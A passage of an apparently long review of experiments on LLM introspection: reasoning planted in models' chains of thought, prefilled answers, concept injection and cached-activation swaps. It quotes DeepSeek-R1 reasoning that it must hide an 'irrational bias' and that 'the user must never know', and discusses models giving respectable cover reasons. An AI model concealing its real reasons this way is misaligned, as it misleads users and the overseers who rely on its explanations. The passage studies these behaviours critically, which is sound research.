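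DeepSeek-R1 may have disclosed planted reasons more often than the table suggests. Hao and colleagues say in one place that they asked the question only when the item was missing, and in another that they asked it after all 30,000 lists with a planted reason. If they asked it every time, they often asked DeepSeek-R1 to explain an omission it hadn't made, and counting only the lists that left the item out would raise its disclosure rate for plausible reasons from 35.3% to about 63%. The two Qwen models' rates would change much less.

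### Could the models still see the planted reason?

Chat software often removes a model's earlier reasoning before the next turn. If that happened here, the model could see its list but not the planted reasoning when it was asked why Einstein was missing. The activations from the planted text would also have been lost, because the software would have computed new ones for the shortened conversation. An honest model could only have said that it didn't know. Any reason it gave would have been a confabulation, not an attempt to conceal the planted reasoning.

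If the planted reason was still in the transcript, the model could have read it. In that case, a model that gave a different reason must have overlooked the planted one, not regarded it as its own, or avoided repeating it.

The paper does not state which format the researchers used for the follow-up question, and it does not link to any code. But some of the replies show that the reasoning was visible at least part of the time. In one, a model wrote that its private reasoning had contained a "highly unprofessional, emotionally charged instruction" to avoid Einstein, which nobody could have guessed from a list of scientists. Hao and colleagues also print two complete conversations with DeepSeek-R1 that include the earlier reasoning. In one, the model refers to having excluded Einstein out of "personal resentment toward humanity" before it writes its explanation.

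The disclosure rates support the same conclusion for Qwen3-235B. It gave the hostile reason in 17.9% of cases, far more often than guessing would explain, and sorting errors are unlikely to account for all of these. The rates are inconclusive for Qwen3-8B, which almost never disclosed hostile reasons and could have guessed some of the plausible ones. For example, one plausible reason for leaving out Coca-Cola was that its marketing had been linked to unhealthy sugar consumption.

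Hao and colleagues ran a control to check that their method could detect disclosure. They planted a reason for leaving Newton off the list of 20th-century scientists, that he lived centuries earlier, and asked the models why he was missing. Across all such questions, each model gave the planted reason more than 95% of the time. But anyone who knows when Newton lived could give this reason without seeing the planted text. The same problem affects another comparison, in which nothing was planted and the models explained why they had included an item. At least 96% of these explanations matched a reason in the original reasoning, but the reasons for including a scientist like Einstein are easy to guess without that reasoning.

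A harmless but arbitrary reason would make a better control. For example, the planted text could exclude Einstein because his name begins with a vowel. Reporting that reason wouldn't require the model to admit anything discreditable, and a model that couldn't see it would be unlikely to guess it.

### Were the models hiding something?

Hao and colleagues conclude that the models systematically conceal the planted reasoning. In one printed conversation, for example, DeepSeek-R1 recalls its hostility, reasons that it can't reveal "that irrational bias", plans a more respectable explanation and adds that "the user must never know".

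However, the set-up encouraged this. The system prompt, the instructions given before the conversation, told the model that its reasoning was private and that the user couldn't see it without permission. The planted text also stated that leaving out Einstein was the model's own decision, not the user's request. In effect, the researchers had written the role of an assistant with a secret, and the model continued in it. In the other printed conversation, the model never mentions the hostility again in its reasoning. It describes the list as intentionally provocative and works out how to defend it.

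The explanations were also sometimes more closely related to the model's reasoning than Hao and colleagues suggest. In both conversations, DeepSeek-R1 continued from the planted text by considering who should replace Einstein, and it looked for names from a range of fields. It later gave diversity of fields as a reason for omitting Einstein. Diversity had influenced which five names it chose, but only after the planted text had ruled Einstein out.

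Another possibility is that the models left out the planted reason because they did not regard it as theirs. To see how placement mattered, Hao and colleagues put the hostile text about Lincoln in three places. When it was in the user's message, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the user had told it to exclude Lincoln. When it was in the system prompt, the model's reasoning attributed it to "the assistant's think section". The model continued the text in the first person only when it was in the model's own reasoning. This suggests the model accepted the reason as its own, but the planted text was already in the first person, and the test covered only one model and one request.

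Other evidence also makes it unlikely that models recognise such text as foreign without saying so. Cywiński and colleagues (2025) state their conclusion in their title, *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering*. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) Claude Sonnet 4.5 did flag most of the reasoning that Wang and colleagues planted, but they had asked it directly whether someone had inserted text.

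Qwen3-235B disclosed plausible reasons four times as often as hostile ones, most likely because it avoided repeating objectionable text. There is no sign that the researchers treated the two kinds differently in the follow-up. If the model had been unable to see its reasoning, or had generally disowned it, both rates should have been low.

Hao and colleagues added two tests between their March preprint and the version published in July 2026. One softened the wording from hating humans to not really liking them, and the other replaced hatred with a wish to deceive humans. Qwen3-235B disclosed these reasons in 19.2% and 19.6% of cases, about as often as the original reason, so the harsh tone and the hatred made little difference. But all three reasons would look bad in an assistant, and developers train assistants not to express such motives.

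A model misleads the user when it leaves out an objectionable reason and offers a respectable one, whether or not it planned to. But Hao and colleagues didn't test objectionable reasons that a model came up with itself, so their results can't show whether models withhold the planted reasons because they are objectionable, because someone planted them, or both.

### What the activations add

Hao and colleagues also looked for signs of concealment inside Qwen3-8B. They measured how strongly three traits, which they called sycophantic (eager to please), evil and dishonest, appeared in the model's activations while it explained an omission. Sycophancy had the highest correlation, at 0.56, followed by evil at 0.44 and dishonesty at 0.41. These are the highest values for any single item, such as Facebook or McDonald's, so typical values are lower.

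The published version compares the model's average sycophancy scores on follow-up questions, just before it began its explanation. The score was −0.26 when nobody had planted a reason, −0.29 when the model went on to disclose a planted hostile reason, and +0.25 when it did not disclose it. The activations therefore seem to differ before the model begins explaining. But Qwen3-8B disclosed only about 1% of the hostile reasons, or roughly 50 replies, and as many as 24 of those came from a single request, so the difference may partly reflect which lists the model was explaining.

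Even if the difference is real, it isn't evidence that the model concealed a reason it had access to, because a model that had no access to the planted text and made up something agreeable might have the same sycophancy score. A more informative test would check whether the model's activations still represented the hostile reason while it wrote a different one. If they did, and if strengthening that representation changed the likelihood of disclosure, the case for concealment would be much stronger.

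### Candour about visible text

The disclosure rate can't measure privileged access, because an outside reader with the full transcript could also have identified the planted reason. If the reason was still in the conversation, a model that disclosed it was being candid about text it could read, and a model that didn't may have known just as much. If the software had removed the reason, the model could only have guessed.

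Candour still matters to users, who usually see only part of a model's reasoning or none of it. But a test of privileged access needs a cause that doesn't appear in the transcript, such as the concepts that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected while a model processed fixed text.

### Wrong results planted in reasoning

A model can check a planted calculation in a way that it can't check a planted dislike of Einstein. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took correct reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written for arithmetic problems and altered digits in the results. They then gave each problem to a model again, with the altered reasoning in the user's message under the words "Below is your previous thought".

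In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991, and the researchers had changed one digit of the 15-digit product. The model redid the multiplication and got the intermediate results right. But when it added 38,697,082 to 159,973,350,017,180 in the last step, it wrote down the altered product, which was off by exactly a million. Its steps therefore appeared to derive an answer that it had taken from the planted text.

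The researchers also altered one digit in the reasoning for six word problems. Judging by the scores, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the wrong result every time, OpenAI's o1 about a third of the time, and o3-mini never. Even when told in the message that the earlier thought was wrong, DeepSeek-R1 still adopted the wrong result about two thirds of the time. It stopped only when the researchers also prefilled its reply with a statement that its previous thinking was incorrect.

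These are small samples, and they don't show how models treat text in their own turn. The altered reasoning was in the user's message, which claimed it was the model's own earlier thought. That claim was false for every model except DeepSeek-R1. A model that adopted the wrong number may have been trusting the user.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?*, put errors directly into models' reasoning and got a much more encouraging result. They used nine open models and 600 competition maths problems that all nine could solve, along with smaller sets of science and logic problems. They cut off a model's correct reasoning at one of five points and changed the latest step, for instance by inserting a faulty step, a made-up mathematical fact or the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic. The model then continued from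 there eight times. In most cases, nearly every problem still came out right in at least five of the eight attempts. Smaller models did worse, and so did models whose reasoning the researchers had changed early on.

The two results are compatible. Von Recum and colleagues changed one step in the model's own reasoning, while Cui and colleagues tested different models and supplied a finished solution with a wrong conclusion. One wrong digit in a long number is also easy to miss, and models generally became more resistant to the error as Cui and colleagues changed more digits.

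The models in von Recum and colleagues' experiment often recovered by expressing doubt with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". When the researchers paraphrased the reasoning without changing its content, the models wrote fewer of these phrases and got more problems wrong. In using them, the models treat the planted step as their own mistake. The researchers scored only the final answers, so the results show whether the models resisted planted errors, not whether they detected them.

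The reliance on doubt may also explain why the planted reasons about Einstein were so effective. If a model doubts a step in a calculation, it can redo the step and find that the planted result is wrong. But there is no correct list of the five greatest scientists, so checking the list would not necessarily lead the model to put Einstein back on it.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models treat an error differently in their own turn by putting identical errors in the assistant's turn and in the user's message. In the simplest case, the error was the answer 3 to the question of what 1 + 1 is. The model corrected this error when it was in the user's message, but when it was in the model's own turn, the model ended the turn without comment.

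Tsui tested 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. The errors ranged from trivial ones like this to mistakes in long maths solutions. Tsui calculated what the paper calls the self-correction blind spot from how often each model still reached the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's turn ÷ success rate with the error in the user's message)

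A model that recovered from 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 40% of the same errors in its own turn would have a blind spot of 50%, because its recovery rate fell by half. The models' average blind spot was 64.5%. They could correct many of the errors when a user made them, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

Khullar and colleagues found that models were often no more lenient towards code planted in their own turn, which seems to conflict with this. But they asked the models to rate the code, while Tsui's models had to interrupt themselves without being asked. A model may be able to judge its own turn critically but rarely do so unprompted.

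The position of the error may also matter. In one condition, the model continued its turn straight after the error, while in the other it began a new turn. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate this difference from the change in role, and so makes claims only about the role in which the error appears, not about whom the model attributes it to. An experimenter could separate the two by placing the error in a completed earlier reply and having the user ask a neutral follow-up question.

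Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. It raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost matching DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length. Models that reason at length generally had little or no blind spot.

Tsui attributes this to training data. Typical training examples for ordinary chat models contain almost no phrases like "wait" or "hold on", while examples of long reasoning contain many. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of such reasoning reduced its blind spot by 76%. Most of these examples weren't about maths, so the model probably learned a habit of checking rather than new mathematical knowledge.

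In two small models, Tsui also found a pattern of activations that distinguished errors in the assistant's turn from errors in the user's message. Subtracting this pattern while the model processed an error in its own turn generally led to more corrections. When Tsui subtracted too much, Llama-3.1-8B occasionally wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as though its own words had come from a user. Adding "Wait" hardly changed the activation pattern, so "Wait" seems to work in some other way.

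"Wait" is also planted text, and after it a model may retract a mistake it never made, so that the transcript reads as if the model had caught the mistake by itself. Testing whether a model can spot its own errors therefore requires errors it really made. In that test, the models Tsui studied had left all the errors uncorrected in their own output, and they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them when the same errors appeared in a user's message. The models may not have known how to correct the rest, whoever seemed to have made them.

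## When a model disowns a planted word, does it check what it had planned to say?

A model could correctly disown a planted word in two ways. It could recompute what it would have said, or it could use a plan, meaning a record, cached just before the planted word, of what it was likely to write next.

Both routes usually lead to the same verdict, so a transcript can't show which one the model took. An outsider who knows the model well could follow the first route, but not the second. To tell the two apart, researchers have to keep the conversation's wording fixed and change the model's activations.

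Lindsey did this with Claude in October 2025, and Asvin G. and Lindsey did it with an open Llama model in May 2026. Lindsey also notes a spectrum between the two routes. A model's early layers stay close to the words of a request, while later layers represent more of what the words mean and what should come next. A verdict could draw on any of these layers.

### Forcing Claude to say "bread"

Lindsey used concept injection. To find the pattern for bread, Lindsey gave Claude the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations just before the reply began, then subtracted the average activations for 100 other words, such as honey, justice and bicycles, to remove what all such requests have in common. Adding the remaining pattern at a chosen layer while the model processes chosen words pushes it towards the concept of bread without changing the text.

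In the experiment, the user showed Claude an ordinary sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word it brought to mind. The researcher filled in Claude's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". The user then asked Claude if it meant to say that or if it was an accident. Claude usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

Lindsey then ran the same kind of conversation but added the bread pattern while Claude processed the sentence, stopping before the planted word. Claude Opus 4.1 was then more likely to say that it had meant the word. Lindsey calls the injection retroactive, though it happens in the conversation's normal order. The researcher writes the whole conversation first, then runs Claude through it from the beginning and adds the pattern when Claude gets to the sentence. The pattern is no longer being added when Claude gets to the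 question, so it can affect the answer only through the cache.

The cache can carry quite specific information of this kind. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts into an opening exchange with fixed wording, they could often tell which one from Qwen's activations at a late layer. In their best set-up, they correctly identified programming 99.9% of the time and death 89% of the time, but never cats or bread.

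Lindsey prints two replies in which Claude also explains why the planted word came to mind. In one, Claude confidently gives a plausible explanation. In the other, about bread, the explanation is so bizarre that Claude backs away from it. Both explanations are confabulations, since the word came to mind only because Lindsey had planted it.

So a model's claim to have meant something may depend on its internal state even when the reason it gives does not. But two examples are little evidence about the reasons models give. The replies in the trials Lindsey counted stopped after 20 tokens, which is long enough to recognise an apology but too short for much explanation.

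The injection also made Claude less accurate. Someone else had planted the word in every trial, so "it was an accident" was always closer to the truth. A person reading only the transcript would have found "bread" an odd response to a crooked painting, with or without the injection. The experiment is therefore evidence that Claude's verdict depends on something outside the transcript, but not that this makes Claude a better judge than a reader.

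### What the controls rule out

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairings of a sentence and a planted word, at several layers and strengths of injection. The apology rate was the share of replies that Claude Sonnet 4 classified as disowning the word. A reply that claimed the word and then backed away from the claim did not count as an apology.

An injection might make Claude accept any planted word just by disturbing the model. To check this, Lindsey also injected the pattern for a random other word. When comparing models, Lindsey measured the fall in apologies from the lower of two baselines, the apology rate with no injection and the rate with a random word. Injecting the matching word still reduced apologies, so disturbance alone can't explain the effect.

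The concept had to be present before the planted word. When Lindsey instead added the "bread" pattern while Claude processed the follow-up question, apologies did not fall by a similar amount. They should have if having the concept active anywhere made Claude more likely to accept the word "bread". The result is what we would expect if Claude were checking the word against an earlier state.

The injected pattern might also overwrite Claude's representation of the sentence. To test this, Lindsey gave Claude the same sentences with the same kind of injection and asked it to repeat them, counting only exact copies as correct.

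The effect also depended on the layer. In Opus 4.1, the injection worked best slightly over halfway through the model. In a companion experiment, Lindsey used the same request and the same kind of injection but let Claude answer freely. Claude was best at naming something close to the injected concept, while still being able to copy the sentence, when the injection was about two thirds of the way through. Injecting at that later layer did not make Claude accept the planted word.

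Lindsey concludes that Claude uses different mechanisms for reporting what is on its mind and for checking what it has said. The result is also hard to explain on either simple account of a disavowal, although Lindsey doesn't discuss this. With the injection at the later layer, Claude would often have said "bread", or something like it, of its own accord. If it had consulted its inclination, or worked out from the altered cache what it would say, it should have claimed the word. Instead, it generally went on apologising. Claude may be checking a rougher sense of what belongs in the conversation, formed earlier in its processing than the choice of a word. The comparison is only approximate, though, because Lindsey scored the free answers by having another model pick the closest of ten words.

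Lindsey tested nine released Claude models and several variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable at the time, showed the largest fall in apologies, and many others showed a smaller one. The smaller effects may be partly luck, because Lindsey took each model's largest fall across all the layers and strengths. If a model apologised 90% of the time regardless of the injection, its rate over 50 trials would typically vary by about 4 percentage points, so the lowest of 50 such rates would be around 10 points below 90% by chance.

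Lindsey suggests that the effect arises because attention heads, the parts of a model that look up information from earlier text, compare the word in Claude's turn with what Claude had expected to say. This is plausible, since tracking whether the text is going as expected helps a model predict what comes next. Lindsey did not look for these heads inside Claude.

The reverse test would strengthen the case. If Claude freely answered "art" to the sentence about the painting, a researcher could subtract the pattern for art from its earlier activations and ask whether it had meant the word. If Claude then disowned its own answer, that would suggest that its ordinary claims depend on an earlier state, as well as those it makes after a researcher adds an artificially strong pattern.

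### More certain about its own words

Asvin G. and Lindsey started from something that happens without any injection. They measured how certain models are about the next token, using entropy. If *p* is the probability of each possible next token, then

entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If a model gives one token a probability of 100%, its entropy is 0. If it gives two tokens a 50% chance each, its entropy is 0.69 nats, and if it divides its probability equally among ten tokens, its entropy is 2.3 nats.

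The chat version of Llama-3.1-70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text. But these texts differ in much more than who wrote them. For a fairer comparison, Asvin G. and Lindsey had five models from different developers answer the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, then measured each model's entropy on all the answers, including its own, with each answer placed in the assistant's turn.

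Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Differences in how predictable the models' prose is don't explain this, because if Llama's prose were the most predictable, all five models should have had their lowest entropy on Llama's answers. Llama also had its lowest entropy on its own text when that text appeared in the user's turn or without any chat formatting, but the difference was largest in the assistant's turn. Telling all the models to write as a pirate or a scientist did not remove the effect.

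The effect comes from the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Before that training, Llama had almost the same entropy on its own text as on other models' text. The effect also depends on model size. Models with about 2 billion parameters did not have lower entropy on their own text, while models with about 70 billion had entropies 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on theirs.

Asvin G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition, but a model can become more certain while processing its own text without representing that text as its own. The text consists mostly of tokens to which the model gave a high probability, so most of them have low surprise. The surprise of a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token before it appeared. A token with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprise of 6.9 nats. Entropy is the expected surprise of the next token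 if that token is drawn from the model's own predictions.

To find out how surprise affects certainty, they fixed a piece of text, added one token to it and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. They repeated this with tokens that ranged from the model's first choice to much less likely ones. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

relative change in entropy ≈ *a* × (surprise − entropy) ÷ entropy + *b*

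The number *a* is how strongly entropy responds to a token that is more surprising than expected, and *b* is the change in entropy when a token is exactly as surprising as expected. For example, if *a* were 0.2 and *b* were 0, a token twice as surprising as expected would raise entropy by 20%. The response to surprise was similar in chat and web text, and before and after chat training. But *b* was strongly negative in chat and close to zero elsewhere, so in chat the model became more certain even after a token that was as surprising as expected.

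Asvin G. and Lindsey found patterns in Llama's activations that tracked how surprising the latest token was. Strengthening the high-surprise patterns raised the model's entropy, and strengthening the low-surprise patterns lowered it.

A planted word that the model found unlikely will therefore leave a trace in the model's activations that isn't in the transcript. If the model used this trace when asked about the word, its answer would be based on information that someone reading only the transcript doesn't have.

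### A plan for what to write about

A chat model seems to settle on a topic before it starts to write. Asvin G. and Lindsey wrote eight pairs of requests like the two about haggis. One request in each pair left the topic open ("Think of a food") and the other named a topic ("Describe haggis"). They sampled 50 replies to each open request. In every case, the chat model's replies covered fewer topics than those of the version without chat training, and its most common topic came up more often.

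They then planted "Haggis is", the model's own opening, in its reply to the open request. In all eight pairs, the model's entropy from that point on was higher than when the same words followed the request to describe haggis. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the chart's caption and the paper's argument are consistent with the result given here.) Without chat training, the model showed the opposite pattern.

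Asvin G. and Lindsey take the higher entropy as a sign that the opening clashed with a plan. The vaguer request might also explain it, since asking for any interesting food gives the model less information about what to write. A useful control would be to plant an opening about the food the model usually picks. If entropy then fell to the level seen with the specific request, vagueness would be an unlikely explanation.

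### Swapping the stored question

In the next experiment, the instructions told Llama-3.1-70B that there was a 50% chance researchers had written the beginning of its reply. The model had to answer the user's request, examine its answer for signs of this, and end with a verdict of either "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

Asvin G. and Lindsey then replaced the cached results for one question with those for its partner. They had matched the questions in length, so each cached entry had a counterpart. They did not change the words of the model's answer or the activations it had already computed for them.

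The researchers did this in two directions. In both, the user had really asked the model to think of a food, and they replaced the stored version of that question with the stored version of "Describe haggis". The model's own choice of pizza is an invented example.

| How the answer began | Correct verdict | Verdict before the swap | Verdict after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Haggis is", planted by the researchers | Prefilled | Prefilled | Not prefilled |
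| The model freely chose to write about pizza | Not prefilled | Not prefilled | Prefilled |

When the opening was planted, the swap made the model much less likely to give the correct verdict, "prefilled". Asvin G. and Lindsey tested this in five domains where a short planted opening reliably led to that verdict (food, sport, chemical elements, art forms and technology). Before the swap, the model gave the verdict a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. Afterwards, the probability was below 0.01 in four domains and 0.16 for elements.

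When the model had chosen its own topic, the swap created a false verdict in all eight domains, which also included historical figures, philosophers and inventions. But eight out of eight is a generous count, because a domain counted as a success if the swap worked at any of the times the researchers tried. A swap made at the first token of the answer worked in only five. The other three may not count against the result, because a model that uses the haggis question from the first word of its answer may go on to write about haggis, and its answer would then match the question.

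The swap still worked when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer and was about to examine that answer. The model therefore makes the comparison when it needs to give a verdict, rather than making it when it first processes a planted opening and reporting the result later.

The late swap is also evidence that the verdict does not depend on surprise. The researchers changed only the stored question, so any surprise signal produced at "Haggis is" was still in the model's activations. Even so, the model now answered that nobody had planted the opening.

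In a more direct test, the researchers calculated how the swap changed the information that later text picked up from the question at each layer. They split that change into the part lying along the patterns that track surprise and entropy, and everything else. Adding only the first part did not change the verdict, while adding only the rest had the same effect as the full swap.

The model's verdict did not seem to rely on the surprise it had originally registered at the opening, which was the clearest trace of the planting that no reader could see. Surprise may still play a role, because the model might use the swapped question to re-estimate how unexpected the opening was.

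In one transcript without a swap, the user asked the model to think of a colour, and part of the answer was planted. The model correctly said so, explaining that a phrase about a summer sky at dusk was "slightly more elaborate than my typical language". The instructions had told it to look for abrupt changes of style. In the swap experiments, however, the verdict changed while the style of the answer stayed the same, so if the model still cited style after a swap, that explanation would be a confabulation. Asvin G. and Lindsey don't report what reasons it gave in those cases.

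### Reading a different question

Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the stored question as holding the model's intention, which the model then compares with its answer. They don't discuss a simpler explanation. Once the model has processed a question, it can access that question only through the cache when it processes later text. If researchers replace the stored version of "Think of a food" with that of "Describe haggis", the model is in effect reading a request to describe haggis from then on.

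Neither result requires the model to check a plan. A person who read only the transcript, with the user's question changed, could reach the same two verdicts. They would suspect that something had gone wrong if the user asked for a description of haggis and the reply was about pizza, but they would see nothing odd in a reply that began "Haggis is".

Rereading could also explain why the model suspected the planted opening. Haggis is a good answer to a request for a food, but "Haggis is" is a strange way to begin the reply, because it doesn't mention choosing a food. When asked to think of a physics concept, the model began one genuine reply printed in the paper with "The concept I've chosen to explain is". A careful outsider might notice the difference, particularly after seeing a few genuine replies.

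The late timing fits this explanation well, since a model that has to check its answer would naturally use the question at that point. The timing may even be evidence that the verdict doesn't depend on a plan held at the very end of the prompt, where the model chooses its first word. If the late swap changed only the user's words, as the description of the method implies, it left any such plan intact, yet the verdict still followed the swapped question. The model could still have stored a broader plan for the topic among the user's words, but the swap replaced that plan and the words together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

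The evidence about surprise also doesn't show whether the model compares the answer's topic with a plan or with the question. Neither comparison requires a record of how surprising each word was.

Researchers could test this further by asking the model, after the swap, to repeat the user's question. If it repeated "Describe haggis", the swap would have done much the same as editing the transcript. They could also edit the question in the visible text and give the edited transcript to a different model. If that model's verdicts changed in the same way, Llama's verdicts would be no evidence of privileged access.

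A stricter test would change the plan without changing the question. For example, a researcher could run two conversations that end in the same open request for a food, only one of which mentions a Scottish supper earlier. The stored version of the request would differ slightly between them, because the model processed it after different text. The researcher could then move that stored version from the supper conversation into the other one and see whether the model now accepted "Haggis is". The request would be worded identically in both, so misreading it couldn't explain a change in the answer. The stored version might also carry some trace of the supper itself, so even this result would need careful interpretation.

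### How far the copying test protects the result about bread

In Lindsey's experiment, the sentence stayed the same, and a copying test checked that Claude could still read it. If Claude can repeat "The painting hung crookedly on the wall" word for word, it presumably hasn't misread it as a sentence about bread. This answers the simplest version of the rereading objection, which the swap experiment leaves open.

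But Claude might read the right words and still misjudge what would fit them. An injection changes only the chosen layer and those after it, so the earlier layers still represent the sentence as it was. Lindsey suggests that Claude may use attention heads in earlier layers to copy text and others in later layers to report what it is thinking about. Claude could therefore copy the sentence perfectly from one part of the cache but judge "bread" using another part, where the injection had altered what the sentence seemed to be about.

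One of Lindsey's 50 sentences, "Fresh bread was baking in the oven", shows what this could look like. "Bread" is an obvious response to it, and any reader would believe that Claude had meant it. With the injection, Claude may treat the sentence about the painting as if "bread" fit there too, even though it can still report that the sentence mentions a painting. The control with the later injection doesn't rule this out, because a sentence can make a word seem fitting only if it comes before the word.

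Derek Shiller makes a closely related argument in *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*. Lindsey recorded the pattern for bread when Claude was about to talk about bread, so the pattern may contain both the concept and a judgement that bread would be natural to mention next. Injecting it could make "bread" seem to belong in the conversation, and the model would then have no reason to treat the word as a mistake.

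Shiller adds that a model could learn this sort of check from ordinary text, without having to recognise its own words. People online sometimes post a string of nonsense and then explain that the cat walked across the keyboard. To predict such text well, a model has to notice when something doesn't follow and expect an excuse or an apology. Reusing expectations it has already computed is also more efficient than working them out again.

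Shiller accepts that Claude probably does return to its earlier processing and objects only to calling this introspection, which is a narrower objection than the one about rereading. If Claude reuses a stored expectation, it uses information that isn't in the transcript. But that expectation could be about how the conversation will go rather than what Claude intends.

The forum post *tests of llm introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, by Morris and Plunkett (2025), describes the general problem. When an experimenter changes a model's internal state and the model's report changes too, the change may have reached the report by a path that doesn't go through that state. In their example, which also involves bread, an injection might make a model say it is thinking about bread only because the injection makes it talk about bread.

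Injecting the same pattern during the follow-up question did not have the same effect, which makes the most direct bypass unlikely here. A less direct bypass remains possible, in which the injection changes how Claude understands the sentence, and that changes its verdict. When Morris and Plunkett wrote, they thought only Lindsey's separate test of whether models detect injections had ruled out bypassing, and they later added a note doubting that it had.

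Researchers could test Shiller's explanation by having the user, not Claude, respond to the painting with "bread", then asking Claude whether the user meant it. If injecting the concept of bread beforehand makes Claude accept the user's word as readily as its own, the injection has probably changed which words seem to fit. If the injection affects only Claude's judgments about words in its own turn, it becomes more likely that Claude is checking its own intention.

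Another option is to plant words that fit equally well. After a sentence about a bakery, "bread" and "flour" would both be sensible answers, but Claude might nearly always choose "bread". Claude would accept either word if it checked only what fits the conversation, but it should disown only "flour" if it checked against a plan. An outsider familiar with Claude's usual choices might also object to "flour", so the test would need to compare Claude's answers with an outsider's.

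## Is the detection self-knowledge or a reaction to anything unusual?

If Claude uses an earlier state to decide whether it meant to say "bread", it has information that a reader of the transcript lacks. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel say introspection requires more than this privileged access. The report must also come from a representation about the model's own state, such as "my answer was a guess". They call this second-order computation because it is about another state of the model, not the task.

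Psychology has a similar distinction. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that perception researchers have spent four decades separating how well people do a task from how well they can tell whether they got it right. Someone may be good at spotting a faint light and still be unable to tell which of their answers were correct.

Everything a model writes depends on its activations, so that dependence can't be enough to make a statement introspective. For example, when a model labels a film review as negative, the label depends on the model's activations but describes the review.

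Singh and colleagues illustrate the second condition with a simple program that measures the overall size of a model's activations and prints "my activations were altered" whenever that size passes a threshold. If injections made the activations larger, the program could detect them reliably, and no reader of the transcript could do the same. But the program wouldn't represent the activations as states of the model, and it would work just as well if it printed an unrelated message.

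Models that disown forced harmful answers may be following a rule of this kind, with the harmfulness of the text as the trigger.

### Pushing a model with words alone

Singh and colleagues were responding mainly to another of Lindsey's experiments, in which Lindsey told Claude that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its mind, then asked whether it detected one. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected about 20% of the injections. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's released models reported no injected thoughts. But "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials, so the answers can't show which of the two Claude was detecting.

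To separate the two possibilities, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone and used text to push the model towards a concept. The user's message opened with many lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi" and "Everything revolves around sushi". The researchers then asked the model whether they had injected a thought, with only "yes" and "no" as options. The table shows how often three of the five models said yes.

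| Model | Nothing done | Real injection | Obsessive prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma wrongly labelled the prompt as an injection almost half the time, far more often than it detected a real one. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which best reproduced Lindsey's result, also labelled many of the prompts as injections. Qwen2.5-72B reported almost nothing in any condition, but the other four models often made this error.

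With only two options, the mistake is understandable. The researchers had described injection as putting "thoughts" into the model's mind, and a page of text about sushi arguably does that. They therefore ran a second version in which the model could also answer that they had manipulated the prompt. These are Llama-3.1-70B's answers to one wording of the question:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Manipulated prompt" |
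|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the obsessive prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama detected interference in most of the injection trials, but it was little better than chance at identifying the type. Its reports of interference named an injection 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% of the time after the obsessive prompt. With another wording, it tended to answer "injection" regardless of what the researchers had done, and Qwen3-32B mostly answered "nothing".

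Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to irregularity. The results fit that conclusion, but in the bottom row of the table, Llama usually said that nothing had happened even though the obsessive prompt was in plain view and anyone who read it would have known that the researchers had manipulated it. Llama's errors therefore reflect poor reading, or a poor grasp of the question, as well as any lack of introspection.

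The injections may also have been unusually easy to confuse with text. The researchers searched for the layer at which each model detected injections most accurately, and it was always among the first eight. In Llama-3.1-70B, it was layer 2 of 80. Activations that early in the model still closely follow the words, so adding a concept there is similar to editing the message. By contrast, Lindsey's injections worked best about two thirds of the way through Claude.

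Singh and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect score would not have met the second condition. A model could achieve one by reading the prompt and using a crude check for unusual states, answering "injection" whenever its state is unusual but the text is not. They also note that a system might monitor its own states well without knowing where they came from. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tests knowledge of the source more directly. It shows a model an image, sometimes injects a concept as well, and asks the model to report separately what it saw and what was injected.

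### Noticing an injection and guessing "apple"

If a model could examine an injected thought, it should be able to identify what the thought was about. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. Neither reported one in 80 combined trials without an injection. But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama at most 12.9%.

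When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" in 74.8% of cases. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. This looks like a default answer, at least for Qwen, which gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. Llama almost never gives that answer to the same request, and Lederman and Mahowald don't explain why "apple" is its most common wrong guess.

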